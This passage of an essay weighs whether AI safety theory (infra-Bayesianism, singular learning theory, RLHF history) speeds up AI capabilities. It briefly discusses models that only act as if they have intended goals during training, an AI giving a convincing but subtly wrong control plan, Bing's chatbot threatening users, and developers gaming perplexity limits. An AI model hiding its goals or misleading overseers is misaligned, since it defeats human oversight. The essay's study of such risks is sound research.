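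Kosoy thinks this matters for safety for several reasons. She wants to prove that an AI system will behave well, and a proof that assumes the system's hypotheses include the exact truth would not apply to the real world. An AI system may also have to reason about itself, or about others who can predict it. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you to take both. People who take one box leave with a million, but a standard theory of rational choice recommends taking both, since your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. You can't hold a perfect model of something that holds a perfect model of you, so your hypotheses can't include an exact model of the predictor. Kosoy says infra-Bayesianism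 gives a fully formal reason to take one box.

### What developers might get from infra-Bayesianism

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies how quickly an agent of this kind can learn. It measures the agent's regret, which is how much less the agent earns than it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. Someone who knew the range of the urn could guarantee 4 per round, so an agent that averages 3.33 has a regret of about 667 after 1,000 rounds. A successful learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero.

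The paper extends an existing measure of difficulty, the decision-estimation coefficient, from single distributions to sets of distributions. An agent's choices can both earn rewards and reveal which hypothesis is right. Roughly, the coefficient is the loss an agent must risk under hypotheses that its choices don't help it distinguish. Appel and Kosoy proved that their version is enough to determine which problems an agent can learn in this sense, although there is a small gap between their upper and lower bounds on regret.

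They also improved on earlier results for two standard problems. In the first, an agent moves between a fixed number of states, and the environment determines what happens next within constraints that the agent has to learn. The best earlier upper bound on regret grew with the two-thirds power of the number of attempts, and the new one grows with the square root. With 100 times as many attempts, the old bound grows about 22-fold and the new one tenfold. In the second problem, the old bound grew with the square of the number of dimensions, and the new one grows in proportion to that number.

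These results concern how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation. The algorithm behind them is computationally inefficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one could do as well on the first problem. It is therefore further from practical use than Schapire's original boosting procedure was.

However, the possible applications Appel and Kosoy mention are commercial: a robot that cooks and cleans around people, a self-driving car among unpredictable drivers, and a system that manages investments while other traders learn to exploit it. Some engineers already plan for the worst case in a narrower way, by training a robot in a simulation and preparing it for a real world that differs from the simulation by a limited amount. This requires a good simulation, but Appel and Kosoy's agent would learn directly from the world. An efficient version might therefore make AI agents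 more capable as well as more cautious.

Kosoy seems to take this possibility seriously. In an online discussion, another participant suggested that a version of infra-Bayesianism that could compete with today's language models would probably be a change to reinforcement learning, loosely inspired by the theory, that made agents generalize more cautiously. Kosoy replied that she did not want to speculate in public about heuristic implementations because "it seems exfohazardous". An exfohazard is information that is safe for the people who have it but harmful if it spreads. In an interview with Will Petillo, she also declined to say much about what would make AI more powerful.

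The other participant accepted her refusal but pointed out that it left them unable to take the discussion further. That participant also did not expect explicitly Bayesian methods, whose reasoning people can inspect, to compete any time soon with huge opaque models at tasks such as predicting language. A third participant was more hopeful about designs that resemble today's neural networks and plan with a model of the world, but called the idea very speculative.

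Kosoy publishes theorems but doesn't discuss shortcuts. She may have a promising one in mind, or she may just think it unwise to encourage people to look for one. Publishing only the theorems is sensible if finding the shortcuts is most of the work, as it was for the researchers who approximated AIXI, but anyone who reads the theorems can still look for shortcuts.

Kosoy's theory is also hard to apply to deep learning, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. It starts with a set of explicit hypotheses, but Kosoy told Petillo that nobody can yet describe mathematically what kinds of hypotheses a deep network learns, which is why deep learning isn't the focus of her research. Until someone can connect the theory to deep networks, her theorems will be of little use to people who train large models, except perhaps as a source of ideas.

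### How a simpler solution can beat a more accurate one

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory with his students and colleagues over more than twenty years. It deals with models in which different settings of the weights can give exactly the same behavior. In many neural networks, for example, you can double the weights going into a unit, halve the weights coming out of it, and leave every output unchanged. This can't happen when you fit a straight line to data, because every choice of slope and intercept gives a different line. Trained networks also have less obvious ways to change the weights without changing the behavior, and some solutions have many more than others. Many standard theorems of statistics don't hold for such models.

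The theory's main measure of this freedom is the local learning coefficient, λ. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has led much of the work on applying the theory to AI safety, explained it with sums of squares in episode 31 of AXRP. If a model has ten weights and its loss (prediction error) near a solution rises with the sum of the squares of the changes in all ten, λ is half the number of squares, or 5. If only eight weights affect the loss, the other two can vary freely and λ is 4. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that the model can reach it with fewer weights set precisely.

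The general definition of λ uses the volume of settings that are near a solution and have a loss within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ, so halving ε divides the volume by about 32 when λ is 5 and by about 16 when it is 4. This definition also works when the loss rises more slowly than the square of the change. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the change adds a quarter to λ, rather than a half.

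A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all possible settings of the weights and shifts the belief as data come in. The free energy of a region, F, is minus the logarithm of the region's share of the belief, up to a constant that is the same for every region. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet use Watanabe's formula for it, which without its smaller terms is:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

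Here n is the number of training samples and L is the average loss per sample at the best point in the region. The first term is the total loss on the data, which grows in proportion to n. The second term is a penalty for needing precise weights, which grows much more slowly. The learner assigns most of its probability to the region with the lowest F.

Suppose one region fits the data better by 0.0001 per sample, but its λ is higher by 10. After a million samples, the better fit contributes 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100, while the extra penalty is 10 × ln(1,000,000), or about 138, so the simpler region is favored. After ten million samples, the better fit contributes 1,000 and the penalty is about 161, so the better-fitting region is favored.

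The change is abrupt. The odds still favor the simpler region by more than 40,000 to one at 1.3 million samples, but they favor the better-fitting region by more than 2,000 to one at 1.5 million. Researchers in the field call such a jump a phase transition, and they hope to detect when a network moves from one way of solving a problem to another.

When two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ is favored. The theory therefore interests people who worry about hidden goals. A model with the goals its designers intended and a model that only acts as if it has them during training may have the same loss on the training data, and designers want to know which of the two their training favors.

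But the formula describes Bayesian learning, while companies train networks by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to a single setting of the weights. Murfet says nobody has rigorously justified the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent, and Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between them a hypothesis with some evidence.

### What researchers have measured in large models

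Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, so researchers estimate it by disturbing the weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual formula:

$$\hat{\lambda}=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\right)$$

Here w* is the trained setting of the weights. A sampling program moves among nearby settings w, pulled toward both low loss and w*. The estimate is the average rise in loss from its value at w*, multiplied by nβ, the strength of the pull toward low loss. If the loss is a sum of eight squares and the pull toward w* is weak, each of the eight directions adds about 1/(2nβ) to the average loss, so the estimate is about 4, the correct value.

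Murfet and his colleagues used such estimates to divide the training of language models with about three million weights into four or five stages, most of which are hard to see in the loss alone. By 2026, researchers had applied the theory's methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a nine-billion-weight model that scores other models' answers. But they had no independent knowledge of how those large models work to check the results against.

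In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran a check on Pythia-1B, an openly released language model with a billion weights. They removed or altered parts of the model to identify which components match brackets, and found 26 out of 144. They then compared the importance of every component with the shape of the loss around its weights at 154 points during training.

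When the loss around a component became steeper, the component usually became more important too, with a median correlation of 0.51 between the changes. However, most of this was a trend shared by the whole model. A count of the directions that matter, which is more closely related to λ than steepness is, was more informative about individual components, but it barely followed the growing importance of the 26 that match brackets. The correlation between the estimated λ and importance in the finished model was 0.64 for artificial strings of brackets but only 0.16 for natural text.

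Ji and colleagues also tested whether estimates of λ contain anything beyond ordinary curvature, which is how steeply the loss rises in each direction. When they disturbed the weights little enough to keep the model's predictions intact, they found almost nothing more, about 0.03% of the estimate at a typical setting. The usual sampling program moves each weight by several times its normal size, which changes what the model predicts. Its estimates did follow the formation of one internal skill, tracking how far back the unclosed bracket is, that none of the local measures picked up. But it isn't clear what an estimate means once the disturbed model no longer behaves like the original.

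This matters for spillovers because engineers have measured curvature for decades, and several common training methods use approximations of it. If λ adds little to curvature in practice, singular learning theory has so far given developers a new explanation of something they could already use. That would limit both its capabilities spillovers and its benefits for safety.

### From measuring networks to steering them

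One way the theory could improve AI is by leading to a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Watanabe proved that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds the unavoidable minimum by about λ/n. If ordinary training worked the same way, an optimizer that found equally good solutions with half the λ would need only half as many samples to do as well on new data. Developers would want such an optimizer because they spend enormous sums on data and computing power. But they already have methods for finding flat regions of the loss, and no well-known model was trained with an optimizer designed around λ.

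Researchers have got further with choosing data. Wang and Murfet call their method patterning. They start with a table, χ, that has a row for each property of the model they care about and a column for each training example. Each entry is the change in the property when training gives that example slightly more weight. To fill in the table, they again sample settings near the trained weights. If the settings that do well on an example also tend to do well on some test, giving the example more weight should improve the result on that test. Changes in the weights of the examples, dh, then lead to changes in the properties, dμ:

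$$d\mu=\chi\,dh \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu$$

The second equation reverses the first, using a generalized inverse of the table (χ†) to find the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired change in the model.

Wang and Murfet first tried this on a language model with three million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, a mechanism that continues repeated sequences. Once "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, the circuit helps the model predict "Potter" the next time it reads "Harry". They made the circuit form sooner by giving some words in the training data more weight, and delayed or prevented its formation by giving those words less.

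They also trained small models to recognize properly nested brackets, using data that a cruder rule also fits. The cruder rule only checks that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones, so it wrongly accepts ")(". They changed the data to raise the λ of one solution, and this changed how many models learned each rule. This is close to what safety researchers want, because it influences what a model does in situations its training data leave open. The induction experiment used the same mathematics to make a model learn a useful skill sooner.

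In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) moved on to a larger model, a reward model with nine billion parameters. Reward models learn from people's preferences to score answers, and developers use the scores to train other models. They tend to score long, heavily formatted answers too highly. The researchers calculated a weight for each of 74,508 pairs of answers in the training data and retrained the model. About 5% of the pairs had negative weights, and for these the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

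On the hard test questions, where the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but it fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on questions where style favors the right answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The new model was also much worse at preferring helpful answers to needless refusals. The researchers traced most of this damage to a small group of training pairs. A second version, designed to avoid such side effects, gained 10.2 points on the hard questions and 1.7 points overall but lost 4.3 points on a separate benchmark.

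This is the closest either theory has come to a spillover. It isn't clearly one yet, because the method mostly traded one kind of accuracy for another, and making a model less sensitive to style is arguably alignment work. But Wang and colleagues point out that their method will work on any bias a benchmark can measure, and nothing in the mathematics limits it to biases. A company could use it to target a lower loss on programming problems instead.

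The data weights calculated with the 9-billion-parameter model also worked, without recalculation, on related models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly on a model from another company. Companies could therefore save money by using a small model to choose data, much as they do by tuning a small model with muP. Patterning could be useful even if it doesn't work for the reasons its theory suggests. Its calculations rely on the same kind of sampling that Ji and colleagues criticize, but a developer would only care whether the retrained model was better.

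Other researchers are extending the theory to reinforcement learning, which companies use to train AI agents. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) suggests measuring how a learned solution responds to changes in the rewards or in the situations where training starts, and then using patterning to steer training. The theory may also develop faster from now on. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 478* that AI agents took about a week and about $135,000 of computation to write a computer-checked proof of the resolution of singularities, a deep theorem of geometry on which Watanabe's work depends. Researchers are already using the proof to extend parts of singular learning theory, and the next useful theorem may become a practical algorithm faster than boosting did.

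### How Murfet and Timaeus judge the risk

Timaeus, a nonprofit formed around Murfet's research agenda, warned when it launched in 2023 that fundamental progress in its field could speed up AI capabilities in the medium term. It said it was asking other alignment researchers for advice and would set up ways to handle the risk. When a reader asked about publication, Timaeus answered that it decided project by project and did not think the projects it was prioritizing posed a significant risk.

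Murfet said on AXRP in 2024 that he and his colleagues had discussed the question with many people and chosen directions that seemed to help alignment enough to justify the help they gave to capabilities. But he had no systematic way to make the comparison. He said his answer could look "extremely foolish" within six months, because a theoretical advance can suddenly explain many things, while an experiment usually yields insight in proportion to the work put into it.

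Murfet's main question is whether AI progress will stall for lack of theory. If companies can reach dangerous capabilities without deep new insight, a little more theory will make little difference to how soon they do. But if they get stuck, a better theory of learning, and of how data affect what a network learns, might show someone how to design better systems. He called this the main way singular learning theory could do harm. He would reconsider the work if progress stalled and theory looked likely to restart it.

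The plateau has not appeared. Murfet and other Timaeus researchers have since moved to Resolution, a larger nonprofit, and in its announcement he and his co-founders describe AI systems that settle open problems in mathematics and rapid improvement in AI coding agents. By his own test, the work still looks acceptable. But the research has changed since he applied the test. In 2024 he named the relationship between data and what networks learn as the knowledge that could help capabilities, and patterning is a method that uses that relationship. The founders also say that a better understanding of deep learning could soon improve post-training, the stage in which companies turn a raw model into a useful product. They mean improvements in alignment, but companies also use this stage to improve their models' skills.

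These judgments also come from people who have devoted their careers to the theory. They know it better than any outsider, and Murfet is unusually open about his doubts, but that doesn't make them neutral. Murfet continues because he thinks it would be "extremely embarrassing" to face a disaster and then learn that a few people thinking hard for a few years could have prevented it. That is a reason to accept some risk of helping capabilities, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

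### Compressed explanations

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, faces similar criticism. It looks for compact mathematical explanations of why a model behaves as it does, which might let people estimate the chance of a disastrous action that is too rare to turn up in testing. A critic in an online discussion called the work clearly dual-use, because someone with a greatly compressed explanation of how an AI system performs a mental task can probably build a system that performs it much more efficiently. This is plausible if the explanation shows which parts of the computation are needed, since an engineer could then leave out the rest. It is less plausible for explanations that only give probabilities. A casino can work out its average profit on a roulette wheel without being able to predict a single spin. Similarly, estimating how often a model will do something dangerous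 doesn't let anyone perform the model's tasks without it. Whether the criticism holds therefore depends on which kind of explanation the researchers find, which they may not be able to choose.

### How to tell that a spillover has begun

The first sign that infra-Bayesianism was advancing capabilities would probably be a mathematical result, such as an efficient algorithm with guarantees close to those that Appel and Kosoy proved. A stronger sign would be a neural network that plans for the worst case and beats an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, given the same data and computing power, at an everyday task such as tidying a room. If the network won only when an opponent was trying to trick it, that would mostly be a gain in safety.

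For singular learning theory, someone could run a direct test now by repeating the reward-model experiment on an ordinary language model, but aiming for better programming or mathematics. They would compare patterning with the original data and with established ways of choosing data, using the same amount of computation for each. A fair test would need benchmarks that nobody had looked at in advance, because Wang and colleagues used their main benchmark both to set their target and to measure success, and consulted the second when choosing their settings. If patterning won clearly, and weights from a small model still worked on a large one, companies would have a reason to adopt it and could learn how from the experiment.

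Signs of adoption would come later and might be hard to see, because a company that used patterning to choose its data might leave no public trace. Researchers who found a good shortcut might also keep quiet, for the reason Kosoy gave. The lack of public success is therefore weaker evidence in the case of these two theories than it would be in a field where people announce what they find.

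## Whether the capabilities would have come anyway, and whether speed is a harm

A theorem can be used in a working AI system without making any capability arrive sooner. It brings a capability forward only by the extra time a company's engineers would have taken to find an equally good method without it, which might be six months or less than a week. Spillovers are therefore a concern only if theoretical research on agency brings capabilities forward by a meaningful amount and if bringing them forward is bad.

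### A few theorists in a crowd

Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, so a few theorists seem unlikely to change its pace by accident. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Steiner roughly estimates that there are 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment researchers. If everyone contributed equally, one person's work for a year would bring AI forward by less than two minutes (1/300,000 of a year). An alignment researcher, who isn't trying to advance capabilities, should contribute less than that.

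Steiner replies that the crowd is much smaller in any particular part of the field. His example is robustness, a system's ability to keep working on unusual inputs. Only about 50 papers at ICML 2022, one of the main machine-learning conferences, dealt with robustness in deep learning, so one good paper was about a fiftieth of the total. Many of those papers offered quick ways to protect current models. Few people look for the kind of robustness that far more powerful AI would need, except those who expect such AI. Steiner guesses that this reduces the effective crowd to about ten.

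The step from 50 to ten is only a guess, and the 50 leaves out other conferences and unpublished company research. Robustness is also only part of the work on AI. Suppose it makes up 1% of the work needed to get from today's systems to superintelligent ones. Someone who does a tenth of the robustness work for a year then brings superintelligence forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. That is 300 times more than the estimate from the crowd argument, but it is still small. The result depends on the researcher's share of the subfield and on how much the subfield matters to capabilities.

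In theory of agency, each researcher does a very large share of the work, because most of the agendas have ten or fewer full-time staff. It is hard to name anyone else who was about to find logical induction when Garrabrant and his colleagues did in 2016. But the small number of researchers is also evidence that the subfield matters little to capabilities. Companies that spend billions of dollars on better AI could easily hire a few dozen mathematicians to study agency. Most have not, presumably because they don't think a lack of such theory is holding them back.

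The companies could be wrong. When a researcher in a popular area has a good idea, someone else will often have it within months. An unusual idea probably won't work, but if it does, there may be nobody else close to finding it, so a theorist can't dismiss the risk by pointing to how many other people work on AI. A 1% chance of bringing powerful AI forward by a year amounts to an expected speedup of almost four days.

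However, other researchers only need to find something that serves the same purpose as the theorem, as engineers did when they fitted curves to experimental results instead of relying on muP. A theory of agency would make capabilities arrive much sooner only if experiments were a poor substitute for it.

### What happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback

Steiner's counterexample to the crowd argument is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its behavior. Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers worked on RLHF before it was profitable.

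Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried it on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A reward model, itself a neural network, learned to give each clip a score, r, that predicted their choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

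By this formula, people should prefer a clip that scores 2 to one that scores 1 about 73% of the time. A second network then learned by trial and error to behave in ways that got high scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The researchers had both safety and capabilities in mind. They cited concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours and hoped to "increase the reach of machine learning". They noted that their method fits cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal theory of how a machine can learn what a person wants, but they built it mainly on earlier experiments with human ratings.

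OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. The model learned to imitate good answers that people had written. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
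3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to get higher scores from the reward model.

People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the RLHF model's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if the original was given a few worked examples. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text provided, the RLHF models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, although Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training. RLHF seems mostly to have made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use.

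OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, in November 2022. Two months later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has tried the basic solution in practice and seen where it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a reward model that learns from expensive human judgments.

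As for capabilities, he thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would increasingly have developed RLHF themselves. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI in those years, including early work on training language models, put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not the top ten. He guessed that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is a little over three days.

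A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the effect was much larger. They argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Only Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked, had also built its own RLHF system. The critic later raised the estimate by half, after UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any consumer app before it.

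Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models already were, which he expected them to notice by GPT-4's release anyway. The disagreement shrank because the critic was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. An extra $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that, which Christiano thought might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. He estimated that OpenAI would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks if it had never released ChatGPT. The critic still thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would speed up advanced AI several times as much as ordinary AI investment.

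They also looked for evidence on whether imitation would have been good enough. An outsider guessed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for threatening users in early 2023, had been through supervised training on conversations but not RLHF. The critic called the chatbot economically unviable and took this as a sign that RLHF had mattered a great deal. Others compared two OpenAI models, one trained on answers that people had rated highly and the other with RLHF, but those models may have differed in other ways.

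Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it did neither good nor harm overall. Christiano replied that when and how people do things still matters. In theoretical work too, anyone who discounts a theorem's harm because someone else would have found it should also discount its benefit, though not necessarily by the same amount. Companies have a stronger reason to look for whatever makes AI more useful than for a proof that it is safe, so without the theorist, they would be more likely to produce the capabilities results than the safety results.

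RLHF shows that a small group can make a capability arrive sooner, at least by days or weeks. But RLHF solved a problem that companies already had, and OpenAI's engineers could put it straight into a product. Neither is true of infra-Bayesianism or logical induction, so a result in the theory of agency should have a much smaller effect unless it is unusually powerful.

### Trial and error

More generally, theory seems to matter less for capabilities than for safety. A company that wants a more capable model can try a hundred ideas, measure the results and keep the two that work, without knowing why they work. The failed ideas waste only time and money. But if a system powerful enough to take control from people turns out to have the wrong goals, there may be no second try. Safety researchers therefore need to know in advance that a design will work, which requires theory. Nate Soares made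 a similar point in MIRI's 2018 update, writing that people can "hill-climb" their way to human-level AI without a clear concept of optimization.

Recent evidence fits the first half of this argument. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using combinations of data and published training recipes from each of the years 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed to reach a given test score about 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, the recipes account for about a third of the gain, measured in halvings of the computation needed. Theory can account for only some of that third, since researchers find most such improvements by experiment. But the large contribution from data is only partly reassuring, because singular learning theory's patterning method is a way of choosing data.

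In a 2026 online discussion of using AI to speed up theoretical safety research, or "theory uplift", one participant asked how theory would help safety in ways it wouldn't also help capabilities. Another answered that theory had hardly affected deep learning in twenty years and that muP was the rare exception. A skeptic objected that many theoretical results just haven't become useful for capabilities yet. For instance, a full understanding of singular learning theory might lead to a better optimizer, and a theory that showed what a model couldn't do might lead someone to build a model that could.

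The skeptic is right that people can benefit from a theory without needing it, just as a map helps people get around a city faster even if they could manage without one. Boosting and muP both helped people who could have carried on without them. The trial-and-error argument suggests that theory is more valuable for safety than for capabilities, but it doesn't show that theory is useless for capabilities.

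The contrast with safety is also less sharp than it first appears. Researchers can improve safety by trial and error when failures are harmless and easy to see, as they did with RLHF. Trial and error also gets harder for capabilities as training runs become more expensive, so companies have more reason to want theories of learning such as the one behind muP.

### When little time is left

Theory also takes time to have an effect. Boosting, for example, took about ten years to go from a question to a practical algorithm. If powerful AI is two years away, a theory that needs ten will arrive too late to speed it up. In the 2018 update, Soares argued that MIRI's theory was less likely to influence capabilities if deep learning was already on the brink of human-level AI. He thought short timelines were plausible, but MIRI's staff disagreed about them, and he didn't want a publication policy that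 was safe only if timelines were short.

The same delay also reduces the value of theory for safety, possibly by more than it reduces the harm. Part of a theory may be enough to suggest a training trick that a company can test in an afternoon, but a guarantee that a system will behave well usually requires the whole theory, evidence that the theory applies to that system, and developers who are willing to use it. A theorist who argues that the work has no time to do harm because powerful AI will arrive within two years should also explain how the work could help before then.

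One possible answer is that the work can apply directly to today's systems. Soares expected most of MIRI's impact to come this way if timelines were short. But a theory that fits today's neural networks well enough to make them safer is also the kind developers could use soonest. Singular learning theory is closer to that than infra-Bayesianism, so short timelines make its side effects relatively more concerning.

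Theoretical research is less likely to speed anything up when timelines are short, but a given speed-up then does more damage. Bringing powerful AI forward by ten days removes about 0.14% of the preparation time if it is twenty years away, but 1.4% if it is two years away.

### AI systems that do the theory

All these delays come from a time when people did the work. AI systems now prove hard theorems and do a growing share of the leading companies' research, and this affects the second premise in opposite ways.

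A new theorem may bring capabilities forward by less now than it would have in 1990, because an AI system might soon have found it anyway. A theorem published in 1990 might otherwise have gone unproved for decades. If a company's AI agents would have proved a result in 2027, a theorist who publishes it in 2026 saves the company at most a year.

But AI can also turn theory into algorithms sooner. Papers like "Logical Induction" have seemed safe partly because few engineers read them and fewer have time to build anything from them. AI agents can read the whole literature and test thousands of variations on an idea. Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, mentions a colleague who worried that future AIs would read anything safety researchers published. If AI shortens the time it takes to turn a theorem into a working method, papers that have been harmless for ten years may not stay harmless.

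Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to speed up this kind of research. He wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November that AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to the recent one in mathematics. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. OpenAI measures progress in it by log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

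Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from OpenAI's figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the new one. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that a large part of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, rather than from having more of it.

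Those figures suggest that OpenAI is improving its methods quickly without help from agent foundations, which makes it less likely that further progress depends on a theorist's result. But they also suggest that a company with a useful theorem could now exploit it quickly.

AI's skill at mathematics could also help safety more than capabilities. One AI researcher argued in September 2026 that companies improve their models mostly with more computing power, better data and small adjustments, none of which requires advanced mathematics. Alignment research, and especially agent foundations, often needs new proofs about agents whose details nobody knows, so a mathematical understanding of AI is necessary for safety but only helpful for capabilities. The researcher accepted that a good theory of deep learning would probably also show people how to improve it, and called this an unavoidable externality.

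In the discussion of theory uplift, several people objected that the hard part of safety research is turning a vague question, such as what it means for a system to have a goal, into a precise mathematical one, rather than finding proofs. One participant thought there were almost no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI. An AI that could prove anything would be of limited use to people who didn't know what to ask it. The reply was that proving things quickly also helps people find better definitions. If a theorist can learn in an hour that a proposed definition of agency counts every rock as an agent, the theorist can discard it and try another the same day.

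The reply is convincing for the parts of theory that already have a mathematical form, such as infra-Bayesianism, and less so for the most basic questions about goals. Either way, safety benefits only if people use AI for this purpose. The September argument includes that condition, which is hard to meet because the companies with the best models and the most computing power also have the strongest reasons to use them to improve pretraining.

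### Whether faster progress is bad

If a theory does bring powerful AI forward by a few days, some people would welcome that. Roughly 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that better science might cure, so delaying a technology that could speed up medicine does harm.

Some people also think faster progress can improve safety. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study, and some critics think their work suffered for it. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when people have nearly dangerous systems, because those systems can show realistic forms of deception.

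Christiano also worries about an overhang, a gap between what AI could already do and what people are using it for. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Companies would have spent less on them, then rushed to catch up when they realized their mistake. He would much rather see the first AI that transforms society come from a $10 billion training run than from a $1 billion one, since slowing investment now leaves room for a faster increase later. He thinks such effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

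*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by staff at the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects this reasoning. It argues that if you see more than a 10% chance that human-level AI will lead to catastrophe, speeding up public progress toward it is "obviously bad", and that exceptions need far better evidence than people usually offer. The overhang argument assumes that companies will rush to close the gap. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that people could agree not to.

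Theorists have a further reason to want more time. Thousands of people can test a model's behavior at once, but no one can work on the tenth step of a theory until someone has taken the ninth. If safety depends on a long chain of new concepts, adding researchers at the last minute will not make up for lost years.

Calls to slow down now come from inside the industry too. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures partly to propose that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) doubt that this is the best way to slow down, partly because developers could game the perplexity measure, but they call slowing down "extremely necessary and urgent".

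Much of the disagreement is about how much safer an extra year would make us. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about eight billion. Even if powerful AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Someone who thinks that researchers would learn little in that year, or that a less careful developer would take the lead, could reasonably expect the delay to lower the risk by less, or even to raise it.

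The answer also depends on when the time is lost. Christiano wrote that bringing forward the public's discovery of AI by a week would do little harm and might even help, partly because so little was happening each week in 2018 to reduce the risk. Far more people now work on safety, and they have capable AI systems to study and to help them. By his reasoning, losing a week does more harm now than it did in 2018, and it is harder to argue that the world still needs to be alerted to AI.

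### Capabilities that might help alignment

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski argues that it also matters which capabilities arrive sooner. He describes a possible disaster in which a company asks an AI system to work out how to control a much more powerful one. The system produces a convincing plan with a hidden mistake, the company trusts it, and nobody notices until it is too late. The AI may have learned to sound right more reliably than to be right, so this could happen even if it isn't plotting anything. Demski had noticed this weakness when models wrote proofs for him.

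Demski therefore suggests that safety researchers might work on making AI reason more coherently, so that it corrects its mistakes and detects gaps in its knowledge. He names logical induction, with its formal guarantees, as a possible source of ideas. Several people he knows had considered this use of logical induction dangerous because it could make AI more capable, but he thinks it could be worth doing for safety.

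Critics in the replies argued that an AI that produces convincing nonsense simply doesn't work very well, and that safety gains nothing if making it work better brings useful and dangerous abilities forward by the same amount of time. They said researchers who wanted better AI assistants could stop work for six months and let the companies build them. One critic added that even good assistants would probably learn to build superintelligence before they learned to align it, because only building it allows trial and error.

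Demski answered that companies can quickly test whether a change improves a model now, but not whether it will cause trouble several generations later. An unreliable AI could therefore help them improve current models while misleading them about later problems. An AI that said "I don't know" would at least warn them. He conceded that the warning wouldn't help if companies were confident enough to ignore it, and that sharing almost any useful insight with such companies would be a bad idea.

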